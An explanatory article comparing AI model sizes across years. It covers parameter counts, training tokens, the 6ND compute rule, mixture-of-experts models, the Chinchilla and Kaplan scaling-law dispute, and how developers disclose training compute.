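# Comparing AI model size across years: parameters, training compute, and the gap between research models and frontier systems

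## What is counted: parameters, training data and training compute

The size of an AI model can mean its number of parameters, the amount of data it was trained on, or the amount of computation the training took. People who call one model ten times bigger than another usually mean that it has ten times as many parameters. The choice of measure rarely matters within a single family of models. OpenAI trained all eight versions of GPT-3, the language model it published in 2020, on the same 300 billion units of text, so the version with the most parameters also took the most computation. The choice matters more when comparing models from different years, because a newer model can be a fifth the size of an older one by one measure and ten times its size by another.

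### Parameters

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. The calculation consists mostly of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its own stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the results on. Those stored numbers are the parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them in many small steps so that the predictions improve. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* compares them to knobs.

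The number of parameters follows from the model's design. For the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the count as twelve times the number of layers times the square of the width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers passed between layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which yields 174 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports an unrounded total of 174.6 billion. Nearly all of the difference is the embedding table, which turns each entry in the model's vocabulary into a list of numbers before the first layer.

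Embeddings make up a much larger share of the parameters in a small model than in a large one. The smallest GPT-3 has 12 layers and a width of 768, so its layers contain about 85 million of its 125 million parameters, leaving roughly a third outside them. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from their counts because this gave cleaner trends, while Brown and colleagues include them. Both conventions are still in use. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a study that relies on many small training runs, describes one of its models as having 100 million parameters without embeddings. That model is larger than the 125-million GPT-3, which has about 85 million parameters when counted the same way.

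### Tokens

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Kaplan and colleagues' 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At the same ratio, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would be a little over 200 billion words.

Tokenizers differ, so the amount of text in a token varies somewhat. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 128,000 for the model it released in December 2024, and a larger vocabulary generally covers the same text in fewer tokens. For this reason, DeepSeek measured prediction error per byte of text when it compared its model with other developers' models. The discrepancy is small compared with the differences in token counts between 2020 and now, which are up to a factor of a hundred.

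A developer can also use the same text more than once. Kaplan and colleagues ran most of their models for 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, which makes 131 billion tokens, drawn from a collection of about 23 billion. Each text therefore went through the model nearly six times. For training compute the number that counts is the tokens processed, repeats included, and the letter D stands for that number below. (Kaplan and colleagues themselves use D for the size of the collection.)

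### From parameters and tokens to operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second.

Training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters performs 2N operations per token.

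The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the layers from last to first, which is called the backward pass. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if each parameter were slightly different, to determine which way to adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the error would change if each number coming into the layer were different, because the adjustments to the previous layer depend on that result. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token.

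A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. One token costs two million operations on the way forward and four million on the way back. Changing the parameters costs extra, but the program does that only once for a large batch of tokens, so the rule ignores it. Adding the two passes and multiplying by the number of tokens gives

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. For GPT-3 this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues, who start from the unrounded parameter count, get 3.14 × 10²³. They also express it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, one of which is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations every second for a day. Such a machine would have needed ten years.

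The rule is an approximation that leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the process by which a transformer relates each token to others in the same stretch of text. This arithmetic involves no parameters and grows with the length of the stretch. Kaplan and colleagues show that it stays small as long as the width of the model is well above a twelfth of that length. For GPT-3, which handled 2,048 tokens at a time, the omission is about 1.4 per cent by their formula.

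In other designs, the number of operations is even less closely tied to the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues count three operations per parameter per token rather than six for T5, an earlier Google model, because only half of its parameters are used for any given token. Image networks often reuse the same parameters at every position in a picture, so they perform far more operations than their parameter count suggests. Embedding tables have the opposite effect, because looking up an entry requires no arithmetic. The largest system in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a survey of 139 systems up to 2021, was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters. That is almost seventy times as many as GPT-3, but recommenders of this type consist mostly of embedding tables. The survey warns that parameter counts are hardly comparable across domains or even architectures.

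Published compute figures can also depend on two counting conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some measuring tools record the pair as one operation where the rule counts two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the institute's current method, also counts two. It doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so it counts an operation on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of its 2024 training run, the same as one on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Modern chips do 8-bit operations faster, so a FLOP count is only a rough guide to the effort or money a training run took.

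### Dense models and mixtures of experts

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters on every token. Many of the largest models since 2023 are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The developer replaces a large block within a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. An expert is just a block of parameters, not a specialist in a subject like law or chemistry, and training determines which tokens go to which expert.

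DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In 58 of its 61 layers, there are 257 experts. One processes every token. A router scores the other 256 on how well they match the token, selects the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. During training, an expert that has been receiving too many tokens becomes less likely to be selected, which keeps the load even. Nine experts out of 257 would be only 3.5 per cent, but the active share of parameters is 5.5 per cent because the parts outside the experts, such as attention, process every token.

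In the rule for training compute, N has to be the active parameters, because the others perform no operations on that token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead of its active parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eighteen times too high. The mistake is easy to make because headlines usually give the total, and the error is large enough to reverse a ranking. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of that when calculated from active parameters, but would seem to have taken three times as much as GPT-4 when calculated from the total.

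The gap between total and active parameters has widened. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, at 46.7 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, a ratio of less than 4. The ratio was 11 for DeepSeek's May 2024 model and 18 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's latest report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, a ratio of 33. A trend line through total parameters therefore reflects both growth in model size and a change in how developers build models.

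Total parameters still matter because all of them have to be in memory while the model runs, and they seem to affect what it can recall. DeepSeek says its smaller V4-Flash model does worse on tests of knowledge because it has fewer parameters. But each parameter in a mixture of experts gets less training than one in a dense model. If the load is even, each of the 256 selectable experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens.

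The following table applies the rule to seven models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for Gopher and Chinchilla, both developed by Google's laboratory DeepMind. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the figures for Olmo 3, developed by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6 × active × tokens) |
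|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.325 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
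| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Gopher has four times the parameters of Chinchilla but took nearly the same compute to train, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on four times as many tokens. Olmo 3 32B has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than three times its compute. Most of the growth in training compute over six years has come from using more tokens. V4-Flash uses a thirteenth as many parameters per token as GPT-3 but was trained on a hundred times as many tokens. Its training compute matches that of PaLM, a dense 540-billion-parameter model from Google released in 2022.

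### Pretraining and post-training

The token counts in the table are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers prepare it for use through post-training. They typically train it first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers now add stages between pretraining and post-training that use selected data or longer texts.

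Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open models. The Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens in post-training, while its 7-billion-parameter version used 5.93 trillion in pretraining. SmolLM3 used 37.5 billion in post-training, after 8 trillion in its first stage and 3.2 trillion in later ones. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours in its full training run.

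Token counts are a poor guide to the compute used in later stages of training. DeepSeek extended the length of text that V3 could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in two short phases. Together these processed about 126 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the number in pretraining, but took more than 4 per cent as much chip time as pretraining. Attention over long texts, which the rule ignores, probably accounts for much of the excess. Reinforcement learning also requires operations to generate the model's own answers before training can use them. For V4, DeepSeek trained a specialist model in each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. No single N and D describes this procedure. Regulators and developers have had to take positions on how much of it to count as training compute, which is partly a matter of definition.

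### Orders of magnitude and growth rates

10²⁴ is ten times as large as 10²³, though the two numbers look alike on the page. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, a factor of a hundred is two, and a factor of a thousand is three. Charts of training compute usually give each order of magnitude the same height, so growth by a constant factor every year appears as a straight line.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A fivefold increase is 2.32 doublings, the logarithm of 5 to base 2, so training compute doubles about every 5.2 months (12 divided by 2.32). The same growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

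The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives a factor of five a year for the most compute-intensive models, but its chart uses Epoch AI's data, so the two figures are not independent evidence. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval is four to six times a year. Those rates give similar doubling times, 6 months and 4.6 months, but over six years fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 4,000 and sixfold growth by about 47,000.

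### Frontier systems and research models

A frontier system is a model that is among the largest or most capable when it is released. When Epoch AI calculates trends, it applies a stricter test and counts only models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The looser definition also includes a model that is among the most capable despite using less training compute than its rivals. A research model is one that researchers outside the leading laboratories can train or study directly, and is usually much smaller. The categories can overlap. For example, DeepSeek published V3's parameters for anyone to download and reported results on a par with the leading closed models of the day.

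Whether a model counts as "small" or "large" depends on the date. GPT-3 was the largest model by training compute in 2020. The largest known training run as of July 2026, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Olmo 3 32B, released in 2025 as a research model, would easily have held the record in 2020, though Grok 4 took nearly 500 times as much compute. The 100-million-parameter model in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* processed 2 billion tokens, which works out at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude below Grok 4. A "small model" in a 2026 paper may be either Olmo 3 32B or the 100-million-parameter model, and a "large" model in a 2020 paper may be smaller than both by one measure and larger by another.

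How much bigger DeepSeek-V3 is than GPT-3 depends on what is counted. DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters, uses about a fifth as many on each token, and took ten times as much compute to train. An engineer needs the total parameter count to work out whether the model fits in memory, and the number used on each token to estimate the work of running it. Training compute is a better starting point than either count for estimating what a model cost to train or how capable it is, but prices and methods have also changed since 2020.

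## Scaling experiments: what a given number of parameters buys

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in quality if one trained on far more tokens. To separate the effects of parameter count and training tokens, researchers train many models that differ only in those two numbers, record how well each predicts text, and fit an equation, called a scaling law, to the results.

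Nearly all of these experiments measure the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text that is new to the model. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla to test their conclusions, and the formula they fitted usually goes by its name:

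L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the training runs.

E is the loss that would remain if model size and training data were both unlimited. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", for example, and the preceding text does not determine which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Each penalty shrinks more and more slowly as N or D grows.

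Hoffmann's group put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt from Epoch AI, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the reported confidence intervals. Its refitted constants, as quoted by Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The calculations below use the refitted values. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

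1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97.

Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens would lower this loss by 0.017 and take the same amount of compute. Neither can fully replace the other. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model could not reach a loss below 1.90 however long it trained.

GPT-3 has two and a half times Chinchilla's parameters but a worse predicted loss, 2.01, because it trained on only 300 billion tokens. Olmo 3 32B has less than half of Chinchilla's parameters but trained on four times as many tokens, and its predicted loss matches Chinchilla's at 1.97. These figures estimate the effect of size and token count alone, assuming data and methods had stayed as they were at DeepMind in 2022. Measured losses would differ because the actual models used different text and tokenizers.

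### The best size for a given amount of compute

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on fewer tokens. Since C = 6 × N × D, the D in the formula equals C/(6N), which leaves a loss that depends on N alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives the compute-optimal size:

N grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β).

The refitted constants give a = 0.51. When α and β are nearly equal, a is close to one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

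Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponent without the formula. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of various sizes at each budget, and plotted loss against size. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as size increases, because small models have too few parameters and large ones use up the budget before they have processed enough text. The size with the lowest loss grew with compute as C^0.49. Another method, which compared the training curves of models of fixed size, gave C^0.50. The results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. That is 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion, and 3.7 trillion for one the size of GPT-3, which was trained on a twelfth of that.

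Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the optimal parameter count grows as C^0.73. For ten times the compute, their law gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives 3.2 times as many of both. The difference is modest for small models but widens with scale. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann's group calculated an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.9 billion under the Chinchilla law. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. Gopher's compute budget was 576 times larger, and extrapolating to it gives about 480 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 69 billion under Chinchilla's.

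Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it. The largest dense models of the next two years had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and developers trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens or fewer. DeepMind tested the alternative with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had also switched to a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but the gain was large, and Chinchilla takes a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher. Parameter counts from 2020 and 2021 are high partly because Kaplan's law had a mistaken exponent, so they make those models look more capable than they are when compared with later ones.

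### Embeddings, warm-up and the disputed exponent

Along with embeddings, Kaplan's group left out the operations of the output layer, which turns the model's last list of numbers into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. They may have done so because the output layer reused the embedding table's parameters. But the output layer, unlike the table, multiplies by every one of those parameters, which is a large part of the computation in a small model.

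Leaving embedding parameters out of the count raises the fitted exponent. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so the count without them grows proportionally faster than the full count. A curve fitted to small models therefore overstates how fast the best model size grows with compute.

Pearce and Song tested whether leaving out embeddings could explain the whole disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of parameters and compute without embeddings, then used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, about the range in Kaplan's study. Fitting these curves gave an exponent for the growth of optimal model size with compute of 0.78 using refitted Chinchilla constants and 0.74 using the original ones. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters,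 and found an exponent of 0.49 when they included embeddings and 0.74 when they left them out.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked at a larger scale, with over 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two text datasets, then made changes to it one after another.

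| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's runs gave 0.88 before the group corrected by calculation for an unsuitable batch size.

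The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and it usually rises during a warm-up at the start of training. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, and the best model size seemed to rise steeply once larger models had trained past the warm-up. The batch size caused a similar problem, because at half a million tokens per step, small models got only a few hundred steps.

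Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that Kaplan's group did not match the learning rate decay to the length of each run. In Porian's experiments, correcting this moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches Chinchilla's value with no decay at all. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives the older kind of explanation, tracing the error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs.

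Parameter counting accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the drop in Porian's table, and training details account for the rest. Pearce and Song attribute more of it to counting, but they started from 0.73, which already included the batch-size correction, and their simulated models went down to a few hundred parameters, where embeddings dominate. Porian's split is probably closer to what happened in 2020 because it comes from real runs at about Kaplan's scale. The two papers agree that a count below about 200 million parameters is ambiguous unless the source says whether it includes embeddings, and that the choice makes almost no difference for frontier systems.

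### One size in three years

DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022, and Meta followed with Llama 2 70B in 2023 and Llama 3 70B in 2024. All three are dense models with 70 billion parameters. (For Chinchilla, the table uses the 1.4 trillion tokens that its developers report, slightly more than the figure in the earlier table.)

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss by the refitted formula |
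|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.96 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 |

Training compute rose almost elevenfold while the parameter count stayed the same. Anyone tracking AI by model size would have recorded no change. The last column doesn't account for the later models' better data and methods, so the true improvement was larger than it shows.

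Llama 3 70B was trained on over ten times as many tokens per parameter as is optimal under the Chinchilla law, a practice called overtraining. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with about 186 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40 per cent less training compute. But that larger model would need 2.7 times as much compute to run, so Llama 3 70B uses less compute overall after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A hundred million people each using a thousand tokens a day would reach that total in less than four months. The smaller model also needs less memory.

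These figures are rough, since 15 trillion tokens is thirty times as many as in the longest run used to fit the formula, but the direction is not in doubt. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and developers who expect many users have a different aim. Overtraining is one reason parameter counts at the frontier stopped rising with compute after 2023.

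### What inactive parameters buy

Recent experiments suggest that neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough on its own in the loss formula for a mixture-of-experts model.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, held training compute fixed and varied the total number of parameters and the sparsity, the share of experts inactive on each token. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best of them had more total parameters than the best dense model but fewer active ones, so each token took fewer operations and the same compute covered more training tokens.

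The result depends on being free to add parameters. When the researchers kept the total fixed and made the model sparser by switching more of it off, the loss fell at first and then rose again. A small model with most of its experts inactive does too little computation on each token. For models that were large relative to their compute budget, however, the best sparsity approached 100 per cent. Adding inactive parameters to a model therefore helps, but they are a poor substitute for active ones when memory limits the total.

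Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured how much compute the inactive parameters save. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They defined efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs to reach it. They varied the number of experts while keeping the operations per token constant, so that the share of experts active ranged from 0.8 to 100 per cent. The lowest active share gave the lowest loss at every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

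They then trained a larger pair of models on the same trillion tokens. One was Ling-mini-beta, a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. Ling-mini-beta used less than a seventh of the compute and finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better test results. Its 16.65 billion inactive parameters made up for its having roughly 5 billion fewer active ones than the dense model.

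One could therefore call Ling-mini-beta the equivalent of a dense model with 6 billion parameters, about seven times its active count and a third of its total. These ratios do not carry over to other models. Tian's group cites DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and performs like a dense model of 7 billion. That is two and a half times its active count and 44 per cent of its total. Estimating the dense equivalent as the geometric mean of the active and total counts gives 6.7 billion for DeepSeekMoE, which is about right, but 3.9 billion for Ling-mini-beta, which is far too low.

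The dense equivalent also depends on the amount of training and the size of the individual experts. Tian and colleagues found that a given design's leverage grows with the compute budget, so the same mixture of experts matches a larger dense model after a longer run. A dense equivalent therefore makes sense for one design at one budget, measured by loss, but there is no fixed rate for converting DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters into dense ones.

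Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted their models' scores on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge regardless of sparsity. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suspect that such tasks depend more on the number of operations per token, but they did not establish this. If they are right, a mixture of experts may match one dense model on knowledge but only a smaller dense model on tasks that require working through a text.

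The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not transfer to mixture-of-experts models either. According to fits by Tian's group, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP the best mixture-of-experts model trains on 1.6 times as many tokens as the best dense model and uses correspondingly fewer operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, so it looks heavily overtrained by the first count and almost exactly compute-optimal by the second.

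Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied why developers stop at a particular sparsity, which the results above do not explain. They worked at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. When they measured compute in FLOP, sparser models were better across the whole range tested, up to 98.5 per cent of parameters inactive on each token. A limit appeared only when they counted time on real hardware, because very sparse models spend more of it moving data between chips, which lowers utilization. In five days on four servers, no configuration more than 96 per cent sparse could complete the computation that the FLOP-based recommendation called for. The best model for that hardware was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. By the share of parameters inactive on each token, DeepSeek-V3 is 94.5 per cent sparse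 and V4-Pro 97 per cent. The best sparsity depends on the chips and the connections between them, so a rising ratio of total to active parameters may partly reflect better hardware.

### Extrapolation from small runs

The largest of Hoffmann's nine budgets was about a 200th of the compute used to train Chinchilla, and less than a 100,000th of the estimate for Grok 4. Extrapolating that far magnifies small differences in the constants. For a model with a trillion parameters, the three methods in the 2022 paper give optimal training sets of 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens. The last figure comes from the formula with its original constants, and the refitted constants lower it to 16 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew somewhat more slowly at high budgets than a power law would predict, so their law may still overestimate it.

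Some evidence suggests that the laws extrapolate well. Porian and colleagues fitted their final law to budgets below 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The optimal model size it predicted for Chinchilla's budget, which was over 20,000 times larger, was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size. But this agreement between two laws doesn't show that a model of that size is the best one possible. DeepMind had only two comparable large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none at sizes in between.

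Later tests of the formula are less favourable. In *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a replacement, the Chinchilla formula's errors on the runs furthest from the fitted range are three to seven times its errors inside that range. The replacement is more accurate in most of these tests, but its errors also grow with distance. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted to runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. On runs with other ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's formula 50 per cent. A law fitted only around 20 tokens per parameter is therefore a weak guide to a model trained on 214 tokens per parameter. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's survey of scaling laws, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), reports that the choice of equation, training set-up and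 fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

Even a law that predicted loss perfectly would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Most of the abilities that people care about do not appear in models as small as Porian's, and the formula covers only pretraining, not what post-training adds. Lower loss also does not always mean better results on a given task. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection and did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

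## Developers' disclosures and the rules on counting compute

The calculations above mostly use parameter and token counts that developers published. Most developers of closed frontier models stopped publishing them in 2023. Any training compute figure that a developer does give depends on which operations the developer chose to count, and regulators have begun to write rules on what to include.

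### From full figures to silence

In 2020, OpenAI published the parameters, layers, width, training tokens and training compute of all eight versions of GPT-3. Google was equally open about PaLM in 2022, reporting its 540 billion parameters, 780 billion training tokens, the number and type of chips (6,144 of Google's TPU v4) and the share of their peak speed that the training run achieved. Anyone could work out the training compute from the parameters and tokens or from the hardware figures, and check that the results agreed.

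OpenAI ended this practice with GPT-4 in March 2023. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gave no model size, hardware, training compute or dataset description, citing competition and safety. Most developers of closed models have since done the same. The figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 above is therefore an outside estimate.

On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a new state of the art or came into wide use. Many of the models without a figure are the newest leading ones, whose figures matter most for plotting a trend. The highest figure in the database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is an estimate. It is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, which held the record in July.

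Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for pretraining loss, which shows how well pretraining went but not how large a model is or how much compute it took. OpenAI's figures covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, so outsiders cannot run the same test on other models. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

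Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that publishing this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He later clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

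### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download. Anyone can count the parameters in the files, and the model's design shows how many are active on each token. The files do not show how many tokens the developer trained the model on, so readers have to rely on the developer for that number. DeepSeek states its token counts and, for V3, the chip-hours used in each stage, but it does not release the training text.

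A fully open release also includes the training data and code. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 this way, so an outsider can count the tokens or repeat part of the training. The institute also published its recipe for Tülu 405B, a model it made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the recipe to calculate the compute of a single step, which nobody outside the company could do for a closed model. In that step, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an 80,000th of the compute used to train the original Llama model.

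The best-documented models also used far less training compute than frontier models. Olmo 3 32B took about an 850th of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Conclusions about how developers divide compute between training stages therefore come mostly from smaller models and from DeepSeek. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies offering reasoning models in early 2025, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods and compute allocation.

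### Why two honest reports can differ

Two developers who train identical models in identical ways could still publish different figures for training compute, because each has to decide what counts as training.

Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben's group estimates that post-training on example answers took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. But post-training took up about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and the Epoch AI essay reports that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. A figure that covers only pretraining therefore describes GPT-3 fairly well but may be well short of the total for a model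 from 2026.

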